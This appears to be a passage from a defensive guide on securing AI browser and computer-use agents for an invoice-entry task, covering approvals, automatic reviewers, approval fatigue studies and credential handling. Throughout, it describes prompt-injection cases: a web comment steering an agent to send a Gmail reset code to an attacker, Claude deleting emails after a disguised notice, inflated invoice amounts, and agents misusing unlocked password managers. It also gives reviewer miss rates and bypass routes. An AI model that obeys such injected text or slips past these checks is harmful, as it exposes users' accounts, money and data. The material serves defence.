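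Approvals normally last for one session, or 30 minutes in sessions that Anthropic's Dispatch feature starts from a message. Some applications trigger an extra warning, which doesn't block anything. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* lists three such warnings: access to a terminal or code editor is "equivalent to shell access", Finder (the Mac file manager) "can read or write any file", and System Settings "can change system settings". For the invoice task, the bookkeeper should refuse all of these applications, because the agent doesn't need them.

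During a Claude session, Anthropic's software hides windows that the user hasn't approved and leaves the terminal running the session out of screenshots, so the terminal's text can't feed back into the model. Pressing Escape stops the agent, and the software intercepts the key so that hostile text can't get Claude to dismiss a dialog with it. The desktop app also lets the user list applications that it should always refuse, but the command-line version doesn't have this list yet.

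These approvals don't isolate Claude from the rest of the computer. In Anthropic's words, "Computer use has no sandbox between Claude and your applications." An approved application can still affect one the user never approved. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an email program that opens Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening. Opening the link may do damage, because the browser may send the user's cookies with the request.

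Anthropic advises against giving Claude access to banking applications or using it to manage financial accounts on the desktop, and it doesn't offer desktop use on its Team or Enterprise plans. Both are good reasons for a company to run the invoice task in a browser with a dedicated account.

OpenAI's Codex also asks the user before it uses each application on a Mac. If the user chooses "Always allow", Codex may use that application in later tasks until the user removes it from a list in the settings. This reduces prompts, but the list needs the same regular review as an allowlist, since an approval meant for one afternoon's work could otherwise last for months. Shell commands and file changes still follow the conversation's sandbox and approval settings.

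Both products also need macOS system permissions to see and operate applications. The products themselves manage the separate approvals for individual applications, so a flaw in either product could expose applications the user never approved. This is another reason to give the agent its own user account.

### Misclassified actions

Permission tiers work only if the software assigns actions to the right ones. Codex, for example, always asks for approval before it uses a connected tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. But the tool's maker has to supply the destructive label, so this rule won't apply to a tool that deletes records but lacks the label. The operator can fix this by assigning tiers to tools during setup and requiring approval for any tool that nobody has reviewed.

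Button labels cause similar mistakes. At books.example, "Save" usually stores a draft, but on a recurring bill it might also schedule the payments. The operator should test each permitted action on different kinds of record and check what changed in the accounts.

Actions the agent may take freely can also add up to a prohibited one. An agent that may not permanently delete messages but may move them to the trash can still cause their permanent deletion if the mail service empties the trash after 30 days. Likewise, an agent that can edit drafts can destroy one by clearing every field. These cases call for limits on quantity or on the final state, such as a rule that the agent may edit only drafts it created in the current batch.

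### Reaching a banned result another way

Banning the payment button at books.example doesn't prevent every payment. The company's bank might email the bookkeeper a link that approves a transfer, so an agent that can open links from mail.example could trigger a payment that way. The agent could also type "approved, pay today" in a draft's notes, and a colleague might then make the payment. The allowlist should stop the agent from opening the bank's link, and the strict limits on each field should stop it from writing the note.

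ChatGPT may use a connected application instead of its cloud browser when the application can complete the task directly. OpenAI describes the cloud browser's confirmations specifically for actions taken in that browser, so if the company also connects its accounting service to ChatGPT, it should check that payments made through the connection need approval too. It would be simpler to leave the accounting service unconnected, or to connect it through an account that can't make payments.

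OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a discontinued product, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner based on a calendar and recent emails. A hostile comment on a web page then directs the agent to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to a malicious site. Reading an email and entering a short code are ordinary actions, but together they could give an attacker access to the user's account. A list of protected actions might miss this attack unless it treats such codes as sensitive data.

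The operator can look for these routes by starting with a result, such as money leaving the company. The bookkeeper would list every account, message, connected service and colleague that can make that happen, then check which of them the agent can reach. Blocking the result at the service, for example by giving the agent an account that can't make payments, closes more of these routes than adding buttons to a prohibited list.

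### When the attacker wants a permitted action

A dishonest supplier delivers goods worth 480 and sends an invoice for 4,800. The agent reads the message, copies the supplier's name, invoice number, amount and due date, and saves a draft bill. It would have taken the same steps on the same sites with the same permissions if the amount were correct. The draft passes every tier in the table above because saving drafts is the agent's job.

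The supplier didn't need prompt injection in this case. But suppose an invoice correctly shows 480, and the message includes an instruction to enter 4,800 because of a late correction. The agent would be following hostile text, but its only visible action would still be saving a draft. If the instruction were to make a payment, the prohibition on payments would stop the agent.

Security engineers recommend least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. For an agent, the strictest policy that still lets it finish a task permits only the actions the task needs. This policy blocks any attack that requires another action. It can't block an attack that uses only the permitted actions, because any policy strict enough to do so would also prevent the agent from finishing the task.

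How much this matters depends on the task. For an agent that only drafts bills, T is small, and the worst result is a bad draft that the bookkeeper may catch. For an agent that pays bills, T includes payments, so a false amount or payee can cost money immediately. Inbox agents have a similar problem. Before Anthropic added new defences to its Chrome extension, it found in a test that Claude deleted a user's emails after reading a message disguised as an employer's notice about mailbox hygiene and stating that no further confirmation was necessary. A ban on deletion would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from deleting old mail for users who want that.

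The operator can reduce the problem by defining actions more narrowly than "save a draft bill". The harness could allow a draft if the amount is within 10% of the company's purchase order, the record of what it agreed to buy, and otherwise hold it for the bookkeeper. For an order of 480, it would allow a draft for 500 but hold one for 4,800. The order must come from the company's own records, because a hostile message could otherwise supply both figures.

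If the batch contains 40 invoices, the harness can also refuse to save a 41st draft, or a second draft with the same supplier and invoice number. An inflated invoice for 520 would still pass all these checks, so the bookkeeper would have to compare it with the goods that arrived, much as they would without an agent.

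## Deciding when to ask a person and when a program may decide

Marking an action as "needs approval" doesn't specify who approves it. The bookkeeper can approve every step, or approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out. Another program, usually a second language model, can review each step instead. The operator can also skip approvals and rely on the limits built into the code and the accounts. These arrangements take very different amounts of the bookkeeper's time, and the one with the most approval requests isn't necessarily the safest.

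### The modes in Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome covers all four arrangements with three modes. The first, "Manually approve", includes two of them. Anthropic's guide says that Claude pauses before each action for the user to allow or deny it, but also describes the plan approval covered earlier, which lets Claude act without a prompt at each step. On some websites, Claude asks before every action unless the user allows all later actions there. The bookkeeper could therefore see one prompt or several hundred in the same mode, and should try a single invoice before starting a batch.

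In "Automatically approve" mode, a classifier compares each action, such as opening a new site or typing into a page, with the user's original request, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. If the action doesn't match, the classifier blocks it, and Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. This mode is the default in the extension's current side panel.

If Claude is blocked repeatedly, it goes back to asking for permission at each step. Repeated blocks can mean that hostile text is steering the agent or that the classifier is wrongly blocking a legitimate task, and a person can usually tell which. The Chrome guide doesn't specify how many blocks trigger this change. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the limit is three in a row or 20 in a session.

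"Skip all approvals" removes both the prompts and the classifier. Anthropic advises using it only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task, which rules out an inbox that accepts mail from strangers. For work that involves money or messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic advises users to watch closely or consider switching to manual approval, which helps only if they read the prompts.

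### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts when too many arrive. Most measurements come from coding agents, where the prompts show commands instead of clicks. Anthropic's engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

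People may approve most commands simply because most are safe, so planting a dangerous command is a better test of carelessness than the approval rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

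Anthropic sells the reviewer and ran the comparison itself. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

People seem to review plans more carefully than individual requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of the requests. Users probably rejected some plans over the coding approach rather than safety, but the rejections still show that they read the plans.

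The best evidence for everyday tasks comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven excessive ones. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

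Users who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, while users in the group with the model blocked 53.9%. The model flagged every excessive action, but it could only refer them to the user, and users approved 46% of them. There were too few prompts for fatigue to explain much of this. More likely, travel insurance looked helpful to someone planning a trip.

The group with standing rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions. The comparison is a little weaker because Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions. Those approvals are another reason to prohibit payments in the invoice task instead of leaving them on "ask".

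Past approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure. A product that relaxes its rules because the bookkeeper has approved the last 50 requests may be relying on approvals the bookkeeper gave without reading the requests.

### How automatic reviewers decide, and how often they are wrong

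Anthropic's engineering account explains how the reviewer in Claude Code replaces the person at the prompt. Fixed rules first let through actions such as reading files and editing files within the project. For everything else, a model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it examines the action again with step-by-step reasoning, and this second judgement determines whether the action is blocked.

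The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which could contain hostile text. Anthropic found that including this material made the reviewer worse at catching actions that users hadn't authorised.

The company measured two kinds of error, all on coding work:

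| Test | Quick judgement only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic but also the least certain, because it represents about nine actions in a sample of 52. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

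In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up a piece of work, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. In the invoice task, a model might similarly take "Deal with the supplier invoices" to include paying them, so the bookkeeper should specify that the agent only prepares drafts.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewer on 128 tasks deliberately made ambiguous about scope or risk. The reviewer missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were file edits within the project, which it doesn't check. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks are much harder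 than normal traffic, and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. But ambiguity is common in office work, and a reviewer can't enforce a boundary that the user never stated.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, including on some tasks that used a browser. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automatic review. Only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the test could reveal little about what the reviewer adds. The effect of review was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer. Trajectory Labs supplied the browser connection, so the tests didn't cover the safeguards in either company's Chrome extension. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, welcomed the results but asked for more independent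 confirmation.

Another weakness is that most reviewers judge an action by its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to clear out old build files. The command runs a script that differs between projects, so it deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another. The paper's system runs each command in a sandbox with no network access, shows the reviewer what changed, and restores the earlier state if the reviewer objects. On tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with this system, compared with at least 35.3% for the six existing systems tested. It wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions.

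An interface agent can't usually rehearse a click this way, because the books.example server acts on the request immediately. For reversible actions, the harness can approximate a rehearsal by opening each saved draft, comparing it with the values it approved, and deleting it if they differ. This method doesn't work for a payment or a sent message.

### A reviewer that doesn't read the page

Chrome's agent also has a second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, that can veto actions. According to Parker, the main model uses the page's content to plan the next action, and the critic checks whether that action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so hostile text on a page can't reach it directly. After a veto, the critic sends feedback to the main model, which can try another plan, or return control to the user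 if it keeps failing. Google Cloud describes the critic in Chrome's auto browse feature the same way.

For the invoice task, the critic should be good at stopping actions unrelated to the task, such as opening the mail-forwarding settings. It would be much worse at catching a false amount, because typing 4,800 into a bill fits the goal of entering invoices and the critic can't see that the amount on the invoice is 480. Parker doesn't specify what the metadata contains. If it includes button labels or the text the agent is about to type, some of the attacker's wording could still reach the critic. Google doesn't report miss or false-alarm rates in either document.

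According to Anthropic, its checks on browser actions have access to the latest screenshot. This helps with clicks, since coordinates alone reveal little about what is being clicked. But the screenshot may also contain the hostile message. The reviewer for coding commands is not exposed to it, so that reviewer's error rates may not apply to the browser checks, even though Anthropic describes the mechanism as the same.

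Chrome also asks the user before certain steps. Ordinary code checks a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and requires confirmation before the agent opens one. For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", which suggests that a model has to recognise when to do so.

### What an approval request must show

Many permission prompts give people too little information to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that some products ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. A useful request shows the exact action, where it will take effect, which data it involves and who asked for it.

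*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows why a task's history matters. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. The user can spot the problem only by learning what the file contains and remembering the original restriction.

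They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
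| The same facts, with one statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging it around the consequence seems to help further, but with 20 people per group the gain over the full log could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, and a bookkeeper who sees one unsafe request a year will probably be less alert.

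The details help only if they are true. In many coding agents, the agent writes the description that the user approves, so hostile text that redirects the agent can also make the description misleading. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, sets out what would prevent this, under the name consent integrity. The idea comes from digital signatures, where the document on the screen must match the one the person signs. Weng has four requirements:

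- Software outside the agent must produce the display from the action itself.
- The display must include the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and whether a deletion is permanent.
- The agent must be unable to cover the prompt or answer it.
- The approval must apply only to that exact action.

To meet the last requirement, Weng's prototype computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved action, and refuses to run anything with a different fingerprint. It rejected all three substitutions in a small test. Weng assumes, but doesn't implement, a secure channel for the prompt and a sandbox that would keep the agent from bypassing the check. Both matter a lot for an interface agent, which may be able to click "Approve" itself if the prompt appears on the desktop it controls. The operator can send the prompt to the bookkeeper's phone, or have the harness block the agent's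 input until the bookkeeper answers.

Software can describe an action truthfully only if it can determine what the action does. On 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs, Weng's prototype flagged 90.0% and silently passed the other 10.0%, all of them through programs on its trusted list. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, which would mean a prompt for nearly every command. Trusting more programs would reduce the prompts but let more abuse through. The same trade-off applies to a harness for books.example, but the task needs only a few operations, so someone can work out each one in advance and have the harness refuse the rest.

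An action's effect can also change while the user is deciding whether to approve it. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. Suppose the bookkeeper approves moving "all messages in the invoices folder" to the archive when there are 40, and another invoice arrives before the agent acts. The agent then also archives the new invoice, which nobody has entered. The request should list the 40 messages, and the harness should ask again if the selection changes.

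For a reply to a supplier, a good request would contain the following:

| Part of the request | What the harness shows |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Send one email from the company's account at mail.example |
| Destination | The full address, and whether it matches the supplier's record |
| Data | The complete text, with the payment date marked as coming from books.example |
| Who asked | The bookkeeper's own words, or a notice that the request doesn't mention a reply |

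The harness can't reliably determine which sentence caused the agent to propose an action, but it can quote the user's request and list the messages the agent has read since. If it also shows the agent's explanation, it should label the explanation as unverified.

### An approval budget for 40 invoices

An approval budget is the amount of attention an arrangement will demand from the approver. Suppose the agent takes seven actions per invoice: it opens the message, opens a blank draft, fills in four fields and saves. A batch of 40 invoices then takes 280 actions.

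Two studies give a range for how long a person takes to make each decision. Yan's participants who approved everything spent 142.1 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 7.9 seconds each. Hossain and colleagues' most effective prompt took 33.2 seconds.

| Arrangement | Prompts per invoice | Prompts for 40 invoices | Minutes at 7.9 seconds | Minutes at 33.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 7 | 280 | 37 | 155 |
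| Approve each completed draft before saving | 1 | 40 | 5 | 22 |
| Approve the plan, then the archiving | 0 | 2 | Under 1 | 1 |
| Automatic reviewer with 0.4% false alarms | About 0.03 | About 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Skip approvals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the bookkeeper needs two minutes to enter an invoice by hand, the whole batch takes 80 minutes. Carefully approving every action by an agent would take almost twice that long. Approving quickly would save time, but the bookkeeper would reach the 50th prompt at the start of the eighth invoice. In Anthropic's study, testers who had seen that many prompts caught only about one dangerous command in 20.

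The two lowest non-zero rows depend on conditions that the operator should check. Claude in Chrome treats downloads as protected actions, so if every invoice is an attachment, an approved plan could still produce 40 more prompts. The estimate of a single false alarm assumes that the rate from coding applies to accounting and that errors are scattered, which may not be true. If the reviewer mistakes the amount field for sensitive data, it could block the agent once on every invoice. The six permitted actions between blocks would keep the agent under Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row, but it would reach the limit of 20 total blocks on the 20th invoice. Manual approval of the other 20 invoices would then take 140 prompts, or about 18 minutes at the quick rate. A trial with three or four invoices would reveal the problem beforehand.

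For this task, an automatic reviewer can add to the one-time approval and field checks recommended earlier by watching for actions that don't fit the request. The bookkeeper can then focus on the exceptions. If the harness holds three invoices because their amounts don't match the purchase orders, the bookkeeper has five decisions to make, including the plan and the archiving. At 33.2 seconds each, these take just under three minutes. Spending ten seconds on each of the 40 saved drafts adds almost seven minutes. The bookkeeper checks these after the agent has acted, which is acceptable for drafts.

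## Keeping passwords, sessions and account access out of the agent's reach

Allowlists, permission tiers and approvals restrict what the agent does, but a fraudster who obtains the bookkeeper's password can sign in to books.example from another computer, where those limits don't apply. So it makes sense to keep the password away from the agent, and several products now offer ways to do this.

Hiding the password doesn't reduce what the agent can do after sign-in. The server still treats every click as the bookkeeper's, so an agent that has never seen the password can change a supplier's bank details if the account allows it. 1Password, whose password manager can sign Claude in to websites, lists this among the risks it accepts. Its software protects the password while entering it into the page, but the agent's behaviour after that depends on the agent product's own safeguards.

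An operator has to prevent both credential theft and session misuse. A password manager helps only with theft. An account with few permissions limits misuse and also makes a stolen password less useful.

### What counts as a credential

A credential is anything that lets its holder use an account. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists session tokens, one-time passwords sent by email and the keys that programs use as credentials. An agent doing the invoice task could come across all of the following.

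| Credential | Where the agent could find it | What its holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The task description, a sign-in form or the browser's saved passwords | Sign in from any computer until the owner changes it |
| Session cookie | The browser profile | Use the account until the session ends |
| One-time code or reset link | The inbox at mail.example | Finish a sign-in or set a new password |
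| Saved card | The browser's autofill | Pay on other sites |
| Access token | A settings page, a file or a connected application | Call the service directly, within the token's permissions |
| Power to grant access | Any signed-in session with a sharing or consent page | Give an outsider access that outlasts the task |

Session cookies need as much care as passwords. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that anyone with a session cookie can enter an account without the password or second factor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* tells people who used that browser not to share cookie or session files with anyone.

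The inbox is the biggest concern in the invoice task. Suppose the operator has given the agent its own account at books.example, limited to drafts, but the bookkeeper's password reset links still arrive in the inbox the agent reads. Hostile text could lead the agent to reset the bookkeeper's password and sign in with full permissions, bypassing the limit on its own account. The company can prevent this by having suppliers write to a separate invoice mailbox and sending codes and reset links to a mailbox the agent can't open.

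### Reducing the agent's authority

The strongest measures reduce what the agent can do with an account, so they are worth considering before any method of hiding the password.

An agent that browses signed out can do only what an ordinary visitor can. OpenAI says its Atlas browser had a logged-out mode in which the agent didn't use existing cookies. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's cloud browser in July 2026 worked only on public pages, accepted no credentials, didn't use password managers, and stopped if a site required sign-in or payment. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August.

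Atlas is no longer available, but an operator can get much the same result by using any browser that has its own storage and never signing in there. The browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app is one such browser, since OpenAI keeps its state separate from the user's Chrome profile. This setup works well for comparing prices or looking up a supplier's public address. It can't be used for the invoice task, and it offers little protection on a company network where internal sites don't require a password.

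The Codex Chrome extension works in the user's own signed-in Chrome. This is convenient for Gmail or Salesforce, but it puts the agent in the same profile as every other session the user has open. In *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI recommends using the Codex app's own browser for public pages that don't require sign-in. Anthropic recommends that Claude in Chrome users consider a separate profile with no access to sensitive accounts.

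When the agent has to sign in, a separate account with few permissions is the next best choice. Earlier sections recommended one because the server at books.example will then refuse payments, but it also limits the damage if the password leaks, since a thief could only save drafts. The service's records will also show which changes came from the agent, and the company can disable the account without locking out the bookkeeper. The main drawbacks are an extra subscription, if the service charges per user, and another account to manage.

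Short-lived, narrow access tokens can further limit an agent's authority. An access token is a string that a service issues to a program, usually for certain operations and a set time. If a token lasts an hour and someone steals it after 50 minutes, they can use it for another ten. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common sign-in standard, requires that nobody pass on more permissions than they hold, and recommends a time limit on each delegation.

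*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) bases the time limit on how much the user trusts the agent. In its example, Alice has three agents, for business, personal and casual use, with different levels of trust. When she delegates access to a website, an authorisation server creates a session key with the lifetime set for that agent's trust level. Alice gives the agent only the key's identifier, which the agent uses to request the key from the server. The server first checks that the agent belongs to a group allowed to have the key, so someone who intercepted the identifier would still have to pass that check.

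Most services issue tokens for their programming interfaces rather than their websites. If books.example offered a token that could only create drafts, the agent could save drafts through a tool and would not need a website session. OpenAI likewise advises ChatGPT users to prefer a connected application when it supports the task directly. The operator should check the connection's permissions first, because some services offer only full access.

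Token systems must also work for agents that run when nobody is present. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for granting one application access to another, assumes that a person consents at the time and that access passes to a single application. An agent may act long after the person has left and call several services in a row. Short-lived tokens are therefore useful, but an agent on a long overnight job may need a way to get new tokens without holding a permanent one.

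### Signing in without showing the model the password

The simplest way to keep a password from an agent is for the user to take over and type it. OpenAI says its discontinued ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user controlled its browser. ChatGPT's cloud browser now pauses at supported sign-in pages and shows a separate form, which sends what the user types directly to the remote browser. The model doesn't see the username or password, and ChatGPT doesn't store them.

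A person can still type a password into a fake site. OpenAI has a second model look for signs of phishing before the form appears, and the user can check the address and inspect the live page, but both checks depend on judgement. The larger problem is that the session persists for future tasks until it expires. If the bookkeeper signs in for Monday's invoices, the agent may still have access to the account on Thursday, when it reads a hostile message during unrelated work.

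A password manager can replace the user's judgement about the address with a comparison in code. With 1Password for Claude, a sign-in works as follows:

1. Claude reaches a sign-in page and asks 1Password for a login.
2. 1Password's desktop app shows the bookkeeper which saved login it would use. The bookkeeper can approve it, choose another or refuse.
3. Claude stops reading the page.
4. 1Password checks that the page matches a website saved with the login, fills in the details, submits the form and verifies that the submission happened.
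5. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude looks again.

Claude receives the login's title, username and saved websites, and is told whether the sign-in worked. 1Password treats the agent's stated reason for the request as untrusted and displays it as plain text, so a hostile page can't use it to imitate the approval window. Each new agent session needs a new approval. The browser extension keeps approved logins encrypted in memory and discards them when the task ends or the browser closes, or after nine hours at most.

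The documents don't explain what makes Claude stop reading. It is presumably Anthropic's software, since Claude's extension captures the page, so the arrangement would depend on both companies' code. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes a beta version for macOS that is off by default on business plans. 1Password says this version doesn't support passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key, and may not work when a site uses a Google account for sign-in.

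Bitwarden, another password manager, is developing an open protocol for the same purpose. Its *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything* describes a toolkit that lets agents request credentials under human oversight. Bitwarden announced the toolkit in March 2026 as an early alpha that was not for production use.

In a third arrangement, the harness holds the password and types it for the agent. This suits jobs that run with nobody present, but it generally hides the password less thoroughly. Browser Use explains that in its current open-source version, the model receives only a secret's name and requests that the harness type the secret. If the secret is tied to a domain, the harness checks the address of the frame that will receive the keystrokes. It gets the address from the browser because the page's scripts might misreport it, and it types nothing if it can't identify the frame.

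Browser Use also removes known secrets from the text it returns to the model, even if they appear reversed or in common encodings. But it doesn't remove them from screenshots, and the model can write code that reads a field's value or the secrets in the program's memory. The documentation says this "is not a sandbox". Browser Use also warns that, in its cloud service, the page and the agent may be able to read a password after the harness types it.

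Browserless, which rents out cloud browsers, tries to close this gap. Its server fetches the secret from 1Password, types it into the field and locks the session so that nothing can read the secret back or capture it. It can also fetch an emailed one-time code and fill it in, so the agent doesn't have to open the message. Browserless records each use but not the secret. These are the company's claims, and an operator can check them with a dummy account by asking the agent to repeat the password it has just used.

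For unattended jobs, cloud browser services generally connect to 1Password through a service account, an account for programs. The account's token is also a credential, because anyone who holds it can fetch the logins it covers. Browserbase has customers set up a vault for this purpose. For the invoice task, that vault should contain only the agent's logins for mail.example and books.example.

### Why code should choose the destination

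An operator could instead give the model the passwords and tell it to use them only on genuine sites. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. It pairs fake sign-in pages with genuine ones for 15 fictional services, including banks, shops and email providers. Each fake page has one of eight faults, such as a misspelled domain or an unencrypted connection. The benchmark counts a leak only if the agent submits secret information to a fake page.

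All seven models leaked information, whether the user asked them to sign in at a given address or only to sort an inbox. The inbox result is especially relevant to the bookkeeper, whose agent reads strangers' mail but doesn't need to sign in anywhere new. The models leaked less often in the inbox test, but they also completed fewer of the genuine requests.

When the user had asked the models to sign in, most of them leaked less and completed more genuine sign-ins if they had a list of trusted domains and instructions to verify addresses. General caution was less useful because it could leave almost all the genuine tasks unfinished. These results suggest that the models lacked the right information as well as good judgement, and an operator can supply that information in advance.

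Ahmed and colleagues also ran 768 cases in which a fake message concerned a real need, such as a bill that was due. The genuine address was available in the agent's records or an earlier email. The models ignored the fake link and signed in at the genuine site without a leak in only 0% to 27.7% of cases. A harness that binds each password to a host can prevent the leak, but the bill may still go unpaid, so the agent should report a refused sign-in to the bookkeeper.

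### One sign-in at books.example

Suppose the agent's session at books.example has expired and the service asks for a password and an emailed code. The table shows where a secret could leak during the new sign-in.

| Step | Screenshot | Model's context | Log or recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bookkeeper describes the task | No | If the description includes the password | If the product keeps the conversation |
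| 2. The agent opens the sign-in page | No, the fields are empty | No | No |
| 3. The model asks for the login by name | No | The name only | The name only |
| 4. The harness or password manager checks the host and fetches the password | No | No | If that software logs the value |
| 5. The same software fills the field | If the page shows the characters | If the agent reads the field | If somebody is recording the browser |
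| 6. The browser submits the form | If submission fails and the field stays full | If the agent reads the full field | If a tool is saving network traffic |
| 7. A one-time code arrives at mail.example | If the agent opens the message | If the agent opens the message | If the product keeps what the agent reads |
| 8. The server sends a session cookie | No | If the agent can run code that reads cookies | If a tool saves traffic or copies the profile |

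The fifth step is hard to protect because the password has to enter the page. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) explains that a filled password is in the DOM, the browser's working copy of the page, before the browser sends it. Most sites display dots, which hide the password from screenshots, but a script can still read it. Pausing the agent until the form is gone, as 1Password for Claude does, protects this step and the next.

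Even careful operators can make mistakes at the sixth step. Recording traffic is a sensible way to find the hosts for an allowlist, but if the recording includes the sign-in, the file may contain both the password and the new session cookie. The operator should start recording after sign-in or use a dummy account, and delete the file once the list is finished. The recording may still contain the session cookie, so the operator should also end that session.

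For the seventh step, the bookkeeper can enter the code from a mailbox the agent doesn't use. The harness could also generate codes itself. Browser Use, for example, can store the seed, the long-lived secret an authenticator app uses to calculate each six-digit code, and type only the current code. This is convenient for unattended work, but it puts the password and the second factor in one program, so anyone who breaks into that program gets both.

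If a secret does get into a screenshot, it is safer to replace the secret, because deleting the screenshot isn't enough. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) observes that ordinary software confines a secret to a few trusted processes, while a secret in a model's context gets copied into systems built to keep and retrieve information. It is hard to find all of those copies.

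### How these protections fail

An agent that controls a browser may also be able to operate its password manager. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) describes an assistant that follows hostile text while the extension is unlocked. The assistant could open 1Password's website, where the extension might sign it in automatically, and then view or edit saved items as the user could. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* reports that in March 2026 Zenity Labs disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser that let hostile content misuse a password manager in a similar way. It also reports that Perplexity had already fixed the flaw in the browser.

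1Password responded with a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to its website. Hall and Sen also recommend locking the extension while browsing untrusted content and turning on confirmation prompts for sensitive items such as contact details and credit cards. The same prompts are optional for logins. When Claude controls a tab, the extension now hides its buttons and suggestions there, even for users who haven't connected the two products. Users of other agents may not have this protection. The simplest fix is to give the agent a browser profile with no password manager, saved passwords or saved cards, unless the task needs them.

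A secret can also reach the wrong domain if the rule for where it may be entered is too broad. If the rule allows a password for books.example on every subdomain, the harness could type it into the customer forum at community.books.example. 1Password acknowledges that a malicious subdomain or a compromised part of a site may still expose a login. The operator should bind the password to the exact host of the sign-in page if the product allows it, and test that the harness does not fill it in over an unencrypted connection.

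Payment forms can lead operators to broaden the rule. A shop may put its card fields in another company's frame, and Browser Use won't type a card number there unless the operator has listed that company's host. Browser Use advises adding only the intended payment provider. Adding the provider's whole parent domain would also unblock the form, but it could expose the card number to unrelated pages.

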